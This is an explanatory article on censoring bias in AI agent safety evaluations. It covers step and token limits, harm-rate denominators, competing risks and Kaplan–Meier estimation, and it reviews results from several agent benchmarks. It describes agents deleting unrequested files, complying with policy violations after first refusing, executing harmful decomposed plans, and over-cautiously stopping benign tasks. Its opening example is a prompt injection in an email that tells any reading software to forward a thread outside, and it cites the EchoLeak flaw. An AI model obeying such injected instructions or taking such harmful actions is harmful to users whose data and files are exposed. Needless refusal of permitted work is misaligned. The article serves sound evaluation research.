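# Censoring bias in AI agent safety evaluations that end episodes early

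## How agent episodes end and what a harm rate counts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or run a command, then read the result and choose the next action. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test agents for safety by running them on tasks in a controlled environment. They usually summarize the results as a harm rate, the share of runs in which the agent did something harmful.

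A run may end because the agent finished or gave up, because the software crashed, or because the allotted steps ran out. Nobody observes what the agent would have done next. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it ends before the event of interest occurs. Censoring bias is the error that arises when an analysis assumes the event would not have happened in the unobserved part, or discards the incomplete cases. The same problem arises in medical trials that close while many patients are still alive. An agent's harm rate therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as on the agent, so two groups can report quite different rates for identical behaviour.

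### One episode and its possible endings

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from the first step until the agent stops or the evaluation stops it. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect last year's invoices from one supplier, save them to a shared drive and email a summary to the accountant. The evaluation counts it as harm if the agent deletes files the user did not ask it to delete or sends private documents to an outsider. The agent searches the mailbox at step 1, opens a thread at step 2 and saves attachments at steps 3 to 5. At step 6 a save fails because the drive is full. The thread also includes a message from a stranger, with an instruction for any software that reads it to forward the thread to an outside address. Such attacks are a practical concern. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft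 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

From here the episode could end in several ways. The agent might find another folder, save the remaining invoices, send the summary and declare the task done at step 9, which is *completion*. It might report that the drive is full and stop, which is *refusal or giving up*. The mail server might fail and crash the run, which is an *error*. At step 7 the agent might issue a command to empty a colleague's folder. A *monitor*, a separate program that checks each action, might then halt the run before the command takes effect. Without a monitor, the command goes through and the evaluation records a *first harm*. Or the agent might keep moving files between folders until the evaluation cuts it off at step 15, the *limit*.

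The testing software partly determines which of these endings can occur. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight coding models repair tasks with injected faults, many of which only a human could clear, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. When they added a tool for handing the task to a human, the share of runs that used up their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. A broken exit can keep a run going after the agent tries to stop. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) recounts an Anthropic report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that a misconfiguration had disabled, then tried seven more times to give up. Because the run continued, a tally of endings would not include those attempts.

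A refusal does not always end an episode. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by default continues the run after a model refusal and scores whatever the agent produced. Similarly, Bouke points out that a monitor that stops the run is one of the ways the run can end, while a monitor that only watches does not change the process.

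### Steps, limits and harm events

A *step* is the unit an evaluation uses to measure an episode's length, and the *limit*, K, is the most steps it allows. Bouke found seventeen different units across 102 agent-safety evaluations. In *Workerville* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in an organisation with simulated users and colleagues, a step is one turn by the agent under test, and every episode lasts five. Chen and colleagues allow 80 steps and count every recorded round, including malformed tool calls and text-only replies. Inspect offers limits on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines a turn as one call to the model, which often produces several messages, so a limit of 30 messages can end an episode well before a limit of 30 turns would. A harm rate "within 15 steps" is therefore ambiguous unless the study states its unit.

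The *harm event* is the first action in an episode that meets the evaluation's definition of harm, and the *harm time* is its step number. If the agent empties the colleague's folder at step 7, the harm time is 7. Restoring the files at step 8 would not make the run safe under *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working alongside people. It classes a run as unsafe if any unsafe action occurs, even when the agent corrects the final state. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on innocent requests with risky consequences, similarly counts halting to consult the user as "deferral" only if the agent has done nothing unsafe beforehand.

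Definitions of harm differ on whether failed attempts count. Chen and colleagues count an unsafe request as a harm even when the system refuses it, so under their rule the command to empty the folder is a harm at step 7 whether or not anything stopped it. An evaluation that counts only effects would record no harm if the monitor stopped the command, and would code the episode as a monitor stop. In that case, the harm count and the recorded ending both depend on the definition.

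Some evaluations end an episode at the first harm, and others let the agent continue. This choice doesn't affect the rate of first harms, because the time of the first harm is recorded either way, but it matters a great deal for measuring the total damage an agent does.

### Hazard, exposure and censoring

The *hazard* of harm at a given step is the probability that harm happens at that step, given that the episode has reached it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, who studied when chatbots abandon a correct answer under pressure, write it as

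h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t),

where T is the time of the event. If 200 email episodes reach step 7 and the agent deletes files at that step in four of them, the hazard at step 7 is 2%, however many episodes began.

*Exposure* is the number of steps during which an agent was under observation and could still have caused a first harm. The episode with a deletion at step 7 contributes seven steps of exposure, and the one that completes at step 9 contributes nine. Evaluations need a rule for borderline cases. Chen and colleagues count a malformed command as a step, even though it cannot delete anything. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) excludes invalid steps under rules fixed in advance.

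*Right-censoring* occurs when observation ends before the harm event. For the agent still moving files at step 15, an analyst knows only that any first harm would have come after that step. In survival problems with several types of event, the standard record pairs a time with a code for what happened then, as *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) sets out. The email episodes become (7, harm), (9, completion) and (15, censored).

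Treating a censored time as a completed one can badly distort a result. *Many Steps into One* (2026) examines an agent memory that stores shortcuts for repeated reasoning, and measures the delay between a shortcut going stale and the agent ceasing to use it. Some stale shortcuts were still in use when the test stream ended. A plain average counted only their uses up to that point, so it gave a lower bound on the average delay. For one family of detection rules, delays adjusted for censoring were seven to eight times longer than the plain average.

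Censoring is *administrative* when it comes at a point fixed by design, whatever happens in the episode. The 15-step limit is an example, since it cuts off careful and reckless episodes alike. Censoring is *informative* when the episodes it cuts off have a higher or lower risk of later harm than those that continue. Suppose the mail server crashes mostly on very large mailboxes, which are also where the drive fills up and the agent starts deleting things. The crashes then remove the riskier episodes and make the agent look safer than it is. A single code in a log can cover both kinds of censoring. Chen and colleagues record a "framework limit" both when a run reaches 80 steps, which is fixed by design, and when the agent gives three text-only replies in a row, which depends on what the agent was doing.

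A *competing event* is an ending after which a first harm can no longer occur in that episode. For example, once the agent has sent the summary and shut down, it will not delete the colleague's folder in that run. Censoring is different because the cut-off episode could have continued to step 30, and a first harm could still have occurred. *Competing Risks* (2025) explains that confusing the two keeps cases in the pool at risk after they should have left it, which inflates the estimated probability of the event.

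Whether an error or monitor stop counts as a competing event or as censoring depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity that the evaluation sets out to estimate. Crashes that will also happen in real use are competing events, because they are part of the conditions under which the agent works, while crashes caused by a flaky test server censor what the analyst would have seen on a working one. The analyst has to choose the estimand, because no amount of data can determine it.

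### Terminated and truncated episodes

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had this confusion years before agent safety did. Its training episodes also usually have a time limit, and for a long time much of its software used one signal for every kind of ending. In Gym, a widely used library of training environments, each step returned a flag called "done". A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that most users treated time-limit endings the same as any other. Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced "done" with two flags. An episode is *terminated* when it reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as success or a fall, and *truncated* when something outside the task, typically a time limit, cuts it short.

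The distinction matters because many learning algorithms estimate the value of a situation, meaning the reward still to be expected from it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for updating that estimate after one step:

- at a true ending, target = r
- otherwise, including at a timeout, target = r + γ v(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, v(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Treating a timeout as a true ending drops the term γ v(s′), which sets the value of later rewards to zero. Pardo and colleagues called this a common mistake. With the correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Current software such as *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, handles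 terminated and truncated steps separately.

An evaluation that marks an episode "safe" because it reached the limit without harm likewise assumes zero future harm, rather than zero future reward. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes a time limit as termination when the limit is inherent to the task, and the same exception applies to harm. A 15-step test of the email agent covers the full length of an episode if the company will deploy the agent with a hard cap of 15 steps, but only the beginning if customers can leave it running all afternoon.

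### One thousand episodes, four harm rates

In a simple example, at each step an agent has a 1% chance of causing harm, a 3% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of hitting an error. Otherwise, with a 95% chance, it continues to the next step. There is no monitor, the agent never gives up, and the evaluation stops each episode at the first harm or after 15 steps.

The probability that an episode is still running after all 15 steps is 0.95¹⁵, or 0.463. The other 0.537 is split among harm, completion and error in the ratio 1:3:1, because that ratio holds at every step. Of 1,000 episodes, about 107 end in harm, 322 in completion and 107 in error, and 463 are still running at the limit (these sum to 999 because of rounding). The average episode lasts 10.7 steps, so the 1,000 episodes supply about 10,700 steps of exposure.

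All four of the following harm rates come from those same episodes.

| Episodes in the denominator | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 107 / 1,000 | 10.7% |
| All except errors | 107 / 893 | 12.0% |
| All except those still running | 107 / 537 | 20% |
| Only those ending in harm or completion | 107 / 429 | 25% |

The 10.7% figure is the probability that a new episode leads to harm within 15 steps, given how often completions and errors occur. Survival analysts call this the *cumulative incidence* of harm at step 15. It is the figure to use for a deployment with the same cap and error rate.

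The 12.0% figure is the harm rate among episodes without errors. An analyst who drops episodes with errors usually wants to know how the agent would behave on reliable infrastructure, and 12.0% slightly overestimates the harm rate there. If the error probability fell to zero while harm stayed at 1% and completion at 3% per step, harm would occur within 15 steps in 11.4% of episodes. The estimate is too high because dropping an episode that crashed at step 8 also drops its seven harmless steps, while every harm stays in the count.

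Of the episodes that ended on their own within the 15 steps, 20% ended in harm. For this agent, the evaluation would also approach that rate if it removed the step limit, because one ending in five is a harm at every step. The two rates would differ for an agent that did most of its harm early or late.

The 25% figure compares harms with completions, and means there was one harm for every three finished tasks. It is useful to a manager who pays per finished task and wants to know how many harmful runs come with them. But it is more than double the chance that a new 15-step episode will cause harm.

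Ordinary software settings determine which of these figures is reported. Inspect scores an episode that reaches a limit but by default leaves one that ended in an error unscored, so a harm evaluation set to tolerate errors would report 12.0% for this agent. It would report 10.7% if the option to score errored episodes were switched on, provided that the scorer marks an errored episode without harm as harmless. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items, of which one is correct, one is incorrect, one hit an error and one could not be graded by the grading model. The reported accuracy is 1/2, and it drops to 1/3 if the software scores the errored item on its partial state and finds it incorrect. An episode that hits the limit nearly always counts as a failure in a test of ability but counts in the agent's favour in a test of harm.

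The gap between 10.7% and 25% is large enough to reverse a ranking if two groups use different denominators, and published results seldom include enough information for readers to check. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) changed only the rules for turning stored runs into scores, and reported results moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. None of the 50 code repositories they audited reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

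### Where the methods come from

Statistical methods for such data have existed for decades. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their method for estimating survival from incomplete observations in 1958. The theory of competing risks covers observations that can end in one of several ways, and Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen gave it a standard estimator in 1978. Sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, covers the related problem of how a conclusion is affected when the investigator decides to stop collecting data based on the data so far.

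Their use on AI agents dates from about 2025. In May of that year, Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time fitted published results on tasks of different lengths from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion by themselves, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. All this work concerns failure at a task, not harm, so it does not justify assuming that harm has a constant hazard per step. The example agent's percentages are fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

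Other studies applied the methods to events within a run. Li and colleagues followed conversations for up to eight turns and treated those with no inconsistent answer as right-censored. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did the same at step 20 for agents that could claim a reward early or wait. Bouke observed in October 2026 that survival analysis of agent trajectories had until then handled one type of event at a time, whereas an agent with a mailbox and a shared drive can finish, stop or do damage at any step.

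## Step and token limits

Evaluators choose the step or token limit, but not when an agent finishes its task or when a mail server fails. They often set the limit based on cost, so it may be far below the number of steps people will let the agent take in real use. A harm rate measured under a limit is a sound estimate of the risk over that many steps. It is biased only if used to estimate the risk of longer use.

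### What a rate at limit K estimates

The cumulative incidence of harm at step K, F(K), is the probability that an episode's first harm occurs by that step. If an evaluation limits episodes to K steps, the share of episodes that include a harm is an unbiased estimate of F(K), because the limit excludes only harms that would have occurred after step K.

Raising the limit by one step adds the episodes that get through K steps without harm and then do harm at the next one:

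F(K + 1) = F(K) + R(K) × h(K + 1)

Here R(K) is the share of episodes still running without harm after K steps, and h(K + 1) is the hazard of harm at the next step. Neither can be negative, so the probability of a first harm cannot fall as the limit rises, provided the agent behaves the same way under both limits. The rate also cannot exceed F(K) + R(K), which it would reach if every episode still running at step K went on to do harm.

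The table applies this to the earlier example agent, whose hazard of harm is 1% at every step.

| Limit K | Still running at the limit | Harm rate, F(K) | Ceiling with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 4.5% | 82% |
| 15 | 46.3% | 10.7% | 57% |
| 30 | 21.5% | 15.7% | 37% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 19.1% | 24% |

The 15-step rate underestimates the rate for a product that stops after 30 steps by about a third, and it is just over half of the 20% that this agent would reach with no limit. The ceiling excludes only a small range of possible rates at 5 steps, when most episodes are still running, but a large range at 60 steps.

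The rule holds when an evaluation records the first harm in each episode. If the evaluation checks only the final state of the files, a higher limit can lower the harm rate, because the agent has more time to restore files it deleted.

### Experiments that varied the limit

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) tested 13 models against a language model that plays a user and tries to get the agent to break a policy, for instance by sending a confidential report outside the company without approval. A turn is one message from this simulated user plus the agent's reply and tool calls, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of hostile conversations in which the agent carried out the forbidden action.

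| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

No model's rate fell as the budget grew. A four-turn test of GPT-4o would find half as many unsafe conversations as a full-length test, and an eight-turn test about three quarters as many. The rate rises partly because the simulated user keeps trying after a refusal. GPT-4o at first refused in 57% of the hostile conversations, and in 27% of those it later complied. When Asif and colleagues switched to a user that ignored the agent's replies, GPT-4o's rate was 11% instead of 22%. Extra turns in this test give the simulated user more chances to adapt and try again, so the rate may not rise as steeply for an agent working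 alone on a long but ordinary task.

Asif and colleagues do not say whether they ran new conversations for each turn budget or truncated the full-length ones. This matters because the simulated user's prompt includes the current turn and the maximum. Many of its attacks begin with harmless requests and escalate later, so it may escalate sooner when it has only four turns. In a separate plot of 16 unsafe conversations, no harm occurred in the first four turns, half of the cases had occurred by turn 11, and the last by turn 19. Yet GPT-4o's harm rate at four turns is already half its final rate. Either the four-turn figures came from new runs in which the simulated user escalated sooner, or the 16 conversations are unrepresentative. Harm rises with the budget in both cases, but the rates at small budgets may not show how often harm occurs early in a long conversation.

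*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes a turn-budget experiment with a clearer design. The benchmark puts agents in workplace scenarios where a simulated user presses them to overstep their authority, and it normally allows four turns. To see what that limit missed, the researchers ran 180 scenarios in separate episodes at limits of 4 and 10 turns. They used five models and kept the model, instructions and judge the same within each pair. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% (78 of 180) at 4 turns to 49.4% (89 of 180) at 10.

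Each scenario was run at both limits, so the significance test uses only the scenarios whose verdict changed. A net rise of 11 unsafe scenarios and the reported p-value of 0.035 fit only one split, in which 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and six from unsafe to safe. Extra turns cannot explain those six, since an agent that did harm within four turns would still have done it in a longer run that began the same way. The two runs of each scenario differed, as one would expect when a language model improvises the user's messages, so some of the 17 must also be due to chance. The net rise of 6.1 percentage points is therefore the figure to use.

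The rise was also uneven. In the 35 scenarios on long-horizon instability, where small errors pile up and the agent skips its checks, the unsafe rate went from 62.9% to 80.0%, with six scenarios turning unsafe and none turning safe. In the 35 scenarios on objective drift, where the agent gradually swaps the user's goal for another, the rate stayed at 62.9%. In the remaining 110 scenarios, covering 14 other kinds of risk, it went from 30.9% to 35.5%. Jia and colleagues deliberately included extra scenarios of the first two kinds. If all 16 kinds counted equally, as they do in the main benchmark, the overall rise would be about 5 points.

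### A low harm rate from runs that never finished

An agent can also have a low harm rate because it runs out of steps before reaching the dangerous action. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built office tasks in which the danger appears only when the agent combines facts from two screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another describes the session as a 40 °C hot tub. The harm event is the final booking confirmation, recorded in the website's log. The shortest route takes 10 to 12 steps, each a single action such as a click, and the limit is 40.

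Every task has a benign twin that differs in one fact. In the spa task's twin, the water is at 32 °C, so the agent should complete the booking. The main results cover the tasks in which the fact about the person is on a page the agent has to open, 450 for each variant. They exclude another 150 in which the fact is in an email that nothing in the task leads to. The results for the five proprietary configurations follow, with the amount of reasoning in brackets.

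| Configuration | Harm on the harmful variant | Twin completed | Twin stopped on purpose | Twin never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (none) | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 0.2% | 41.8% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-6.1-sol (low) | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol (high) | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% | 74.7% |

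GPT-6.1-sol at high effort reached the 40-step limit in 93% of its runs on the harmful variant. Its measured harm rate is among the lowest in the table, but by the ceiling formula, its rate with no limit could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 93%.

An agent that ignored the danger would confirm the harmful booking about as often as its harmless twin, because the two tasks are otherwise the same. For GPT-6.1-sol at high effort, that would mean harm in 24.2% of runs, or about 109 of 450. The actual number is about one. The model was therefore cautious in the quarter of tasks it was able to finish, but the evaluation provides almost no evidence about the other three quarters. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, left only 0.7% of the twins unfinished but deliberately stopped in 20.9% of them, so its harm rate of zero reflects caution, some of it excessive.

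Zhou and colleagues attribute the 0.2% to non-completion rather than refusal. This is mostly right, but the model ran out of steps on 93% of the harmful tasks and failed to finish only 74.7% of the harmless ones. The gap of about 18 points suggests that the danger made some runs longer, perhaps because the agent rechecked pages. If so, the step limit cut off harmful tasks more often than harmless ones, which is a form of informative censoring.

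Dividing the harm rate by the twin's completion rate gives a rough correction for agents that often fail to finish. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, did harm in 45.8% of runs, compared with 78.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning. But UI-TARS completed only 60.0% of the twins, while DeepSeek completed 99.1%. The corrected harm rates are 76% and 79%, so the apparent difference in safety almost disappears. The correction assumes that the tasks an agent can finish are as tempting as the rest, which is a much stronger assumption for an agent that finishes a quarter of its tasks than for one that finishes most of them.

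### Unequal limits

If two agents run under different limits, the difference between their harm rates reflects both how they behave and how much opportunity each had to do harm. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, introduced OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from the surroundings or from carrying out the task. They allowed open-source models 20 steps per task and Claude-based agents 15, because Claude cost more to run and was better at navigating the screen. They counted a task as harmful if any of three runs did harm, so Claude-based agents had at most 45 steps in which to do harm, and open-source models had at most 60. Every open-source model did harm on more than 90% of tasks, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

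The unequal limits could only have favoured Claude. The size of the advantage depends on how many Claude runs were still going at step 15. It could matter because Ding and colleagues count only concrete outcomes as harmful, such as typing a password into a phishing page rather than just opening it, and these tend to come late in a task. But when the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, so much of their lead probably comes from refusals that no limit would affect. Counting the open models' harms in the existing logs only up to step 15 could settle the question, because it would put both groups under the same limit.

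A second comparison in the same study is more exposed to this problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's harm rate rose from 73.0% when it worked alone to 92.7% inside CoAct-1, a system in which one model plans and another operates the screen. CoAct-1 allowed up to five rounds of up to five steps, or 25 steps in total, while Sonnet alone was limited to 15. Ding and colleagues attribute the rise to planning, which breaks a task into small pieces that look harmless individually. Their better evidence for this comes from a test of Sonnet alone on 43 tasks. Its harm rate was 27.9% when it was given the original request and 79.1% when it was given the planner's list of pieces. Splitting up the task clearly raises the harm rate, but the extra steps may account for part of the 20-point rise with CoAct-1.

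In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) noticed the problem in their own design and partly corrected it. They tested customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks, with limits of 15 turns for the model GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B. A turn is one cycle of user message, agent action and system response. In the simplest set-up, GLM-4-9B completed 28.7% of airline tasks and GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7%. When they recounted GLM-4-9B's successes at 15 turns, its rate fell below GPT-OSS-20B's. Two of their tables give different figures for the recount, 17.3% and 22.0%, but both are below 22.7%.

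The recount covered success but not policy violations, where the limits matter just as much. GLM-4-9B used invented or ungrounded identifiers in 68.9% of its airline episodes, against 14.4% for GPT-OSS-20B. GLM-4-9B's 15 extra turns may explain some of that gap. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B had the higher rate despite its lower limit, 93.7% against 45.9%, so the unequal limits cannot have created that gap and may have hidden part of it.

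Token limits affect agents unequally because some agents use more tokens per step than others. Sah and colleagues compared a plain agent with one that plans and checks every action before taking it. With GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, 95% of the plain agent's episodes used no more than about 53,000 tokens, while the median episode of the planning and checking agent used about 87,000. A limit of 53,000 tokens would cut off about one in twenty of the plain agent's episodes and more than half of the other agent's. The planning and checking agent would then look safer partly because more of its episodes were cut off, and a reader might attribute the difference to the checking.

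Evaluations can also treat step and token limits differently. Zhou and colleagues use the log to score runs that reach the 40-step limit, so these runs usually count as free of harm. They set aside runs that exhaust the reasoning token limit and report them separately. As a result, an agent's harm rate falls if it gets stuck repeating actions, but not if it gets stuck reasoning.

### When a short limit is enough

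Some evidence suggests that longer runs would add little. Sah and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks with seven limits, from 10 to 80 turns. The success rate rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30, then stayed flat. The share of tasks completed without a violation stayed near zero at every limit. They conclude that weak reasoning, rather than a shortage of turns, limits the agent's performance.

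This experiment is weaker evidence about harm than about ability, because it did not report violation rates at each limit, and an agent that makes no progress can still break rules. The main retail results are more informative about harm. GPT-OSS-20B had already used an ungrounded identifier in 93.7% of episodes within 15 turns, so a longer limit could raise that rate by at most 6.3 percentage points. A short limit was enough there because the agent broke the rule very early in almost every episode.

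Other evidence for short limits comes from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, where Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe episodes and found that the first unsafe act came within two turns in 93 of them (54.7%). These episodes came from the main evaluation of 12 models, which stopped at four turns, so the 54.7% is a share of only the failures that occur within four turns. Because the sample could not include later failures, it can't establish that most harm happens early.

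A steady hazard would produce much the same figure. If the hazard is 9% at every turn and no episode ends early for another reason, 17.2% of episodes fail within two turns and 31.4% within four. This means 54.7% of the failures in the first four turns occur in the first two. The finding is therefore compatible with a risk that does not fade after turn 4.

The share of failures that began early also varied by model. Nine of the ten analysed failures of GPT-4o mini began within two turns, compared with none of the ten for Gemini 3 Flash. A two-turn test would have missed all ten of the Gemini failures, so shortening a test can change which model looks safer. These small groups of failures were chosen for analysis and do not show the models' overall failure rates.

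On OS-BLIND, Ding and colleagues found that refusals after step 5 were extremely rare, so a short test would record nearly all the refusals but could still miss harm. In the tasks of Zhou and colleagues, no agent stopped on reading the initial email, and about half of the stops came at the booking form, several screens later. A short limit on these tasks would therefore miss cautious stops as well as harm.

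A short limit is enough when the product will have the same limit. It is also enough when few episodes reach it, because the ceiling on the harm rate is then close to the measured rate. This is often the case when the harm can happen only at one known point and the limit leaves plenty of steps to reach it. For example, Qwen3.8-Max without reasoning completed 99.6% of the benign twins within 40 steps and did harm on 91.6% of the harmful variants. More steps would hardly change either number. The same 40 steps were far too few for GPT-6.1-sol at high effort, so whether a limit is long enough depends on the agent as well as the task.

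### Reading lower limits off longer runs

An evaluator can get harm rates at several step limits from one set of runs at the highest limit, provided the log records the step of the first harm in each episode. The rate at a lower limit K is the number of episodes whose first harm came at or before step K, divided by the number of episodes that began. For the example agent, 1,000 episodes with a limit of 30 steps would yield about 157 harms, with about 107 of them by step 15 and 45 by step 5. The harm rates would therefore be about 15.7% at 30 steps, 10.7% at 15 and 4.5% at 5.

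Sah and colleagues used the same episodes to measure task success at different turn limits. In the simplest set-up, GLM-4-9B had completed 2.7% of airline tasks by turn 5, 14.7% by turn 10, 22.0% by turn 15 and 28.7% by turn 30. This method saves money and removes chance differences between separate runs. Each lower limit uses the opening part of the same episodes, so the measured rate can never fall as the limit rises. With this method, the six scenarios that turned from unsafe to safe in the experiment by Jia and colleagues could not have done so.

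The method can estimate results only for limits shorter than the one used in the runs. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's success in the simplest set-up was the same at 30 turns as at 15, and they take this as confirmation that its 15-turn limit did not reduce performance. But those runs had stopped at turn 15, so the measured success rate could not rise after that. Only their separate experiment, with limits of up to 80 turns, provides evidence on this question, and it covered only retail. Estimating harm beyond the longest run requires further assumptions about the hazard.

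Logs often lack the detail that the method needs. Jia and colleagues have a language model label each whole episode safe or unsafe. That label doesn't show whether the harm came at turn 2 or turn 9, so someone has to find the first unsafe act in the transcript, as Jia and colleagues did for the 170 failures. For token limits, the log must also record how many tokens the agent had used when the harm occurred.

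The central assumption is that neither the agent nor any simulated user adapts to the limit. An agent that knows it has 10 steps may skip checks that it would make with 50, in which case the first 10 steps of a 50-step run misrepresent its behaviour under the shorter limit. A simulated user may also pace an attack to fit the available turns, which is why the missing detail about fresh runs in *BLINDSPOT* matters so much.

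An experiment with CoAct-1 gives direct evidence that a limit can change behaviour. Ding and colleagues kept the total at 20 steps on 80 tasks and varied how many steps the operating model could take on each piece of work, with the planner adjusting its instructions to fit. The planner refused 5 of the 80 tasks when each piece could last only 2 steps, and 15 when a single piece could last all 20, because it then had to write out the whole plan, which made the danger easier to see. The refusal rate under the 2-step limit therefore could not have been inferred from the 20-step runs.

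To check this assumption, the evaluator can rerun some tasks at the lower limit and compare their harm rate with the rate up to the same point in the longer runs of those tasks. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the agent or the simulated user is responding to the limit, and each limit needs its own runs.

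## Estimating time to harm with the Kaplan–Meier method

Dividing the number of harms up to step K by the number of episodes works only if every episode without a harm lasted at least K steps. Often some end sooner, for example because the evaluator gave most episodes a short limit to save money, pooled runs from two projects with different limits, or lost some runs to a power cut. The Kaplan–Meier method uses these incomplete episodes for the steps they did cover. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, Kaplan and Meier (1958) used the terms "deaths" and "losses", such as patients who moved away during a study, but noted that a death can stand for any event. In an agent evaluation, a death is the first harm in an episode and a loss is a censored episode.

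This form of the method suits evaluations where episodes end only in harm or censoring. If an analyst codes completed episodes as censored, the curve no longer gives the probability of harm. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* gives a similar warning about competing events in medicine.

### The estimator

An episode gets past step t without harm only if it gets past every step up to t. The probability of doing so, S(t), is therefore a product:

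S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Here h(1) is the hazard of harm at step 1, and so on. To estimate the hazard at a step, divide the number of harms at that step, d, by the number of episodes at risk, r. An episode is at risk at a step if it reached that step without harm and was still under observation. Where no harm occurred, the estimated hazard is zero and the factor is 1, so only the steps with harms matter:

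Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / rⱼ), taken over all harm times tⱼ up to t

The estimated probability of harm by step t is 1 − Ŝ(t).

A censored episode enters this formula only through r. If the limit stops an episode after step 6, the evaluator has seen it pass steps 1 to 6 without harm, so it counts in the denominator at each of those steps. Nobody observed what it would have done from step 7 on, so it counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator at those later steps. If a harm and a censoring fall on the same step, Kaplan and Meier's convention places the harm first. An episode with a limit of nine steps therefore counts as at risk at step 9, as it should, because the agent takes its ninth step.

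Removing censored episodes doesn't bias the estimate only if they would have faced the same hazard as the episodes that continued. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) states that the cases censored at any time must represent all those still at risk. Assigning episode limits at random meets this condition if the agent doesn't adapt to its limit. Crashes that mostly end the riskier episodes violate it, and the analysis then needs weights.

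Independent censoring is hard to check afterwards. Kaplan and Meier point out that a list of times and ending codes is never enough to detect a violation, because some model with independent censoring will always fit the list. An evaluator who also knows the limit assigned to every episode can look for violations by estimating a separate curve for each limit and comparing the curves over the steps they share.

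### Ten episodes worked by hand

Suppose an email agent watches an inbox, a task with no natural end. The evaluator randomly gives each of ten episodes a limit of 6, 10 or 20 steps. Three episodes end in harm, at steps 4, 9 and 14. Two reach their limit at step 6, two at step 10 and three at step 20.

| Step | At risk | Harms | Censored after the step | Factor | Survival | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
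| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.579 | 42.1% |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.579 | 42.1% |

The estimated probability of harm by step 20 is 42.1%. Counting all the censored episodes as safe would give 3/10, or 30%. This is too low, because four of those seven episodes stopped well before step 20, and the agent might have caused harm if they had continued.

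Dropping those four episodes would give 3/6, or 50%. As with dropping crashed episodes, this overestimates the risk, because it keeps every harm but reduces the number of episodes.

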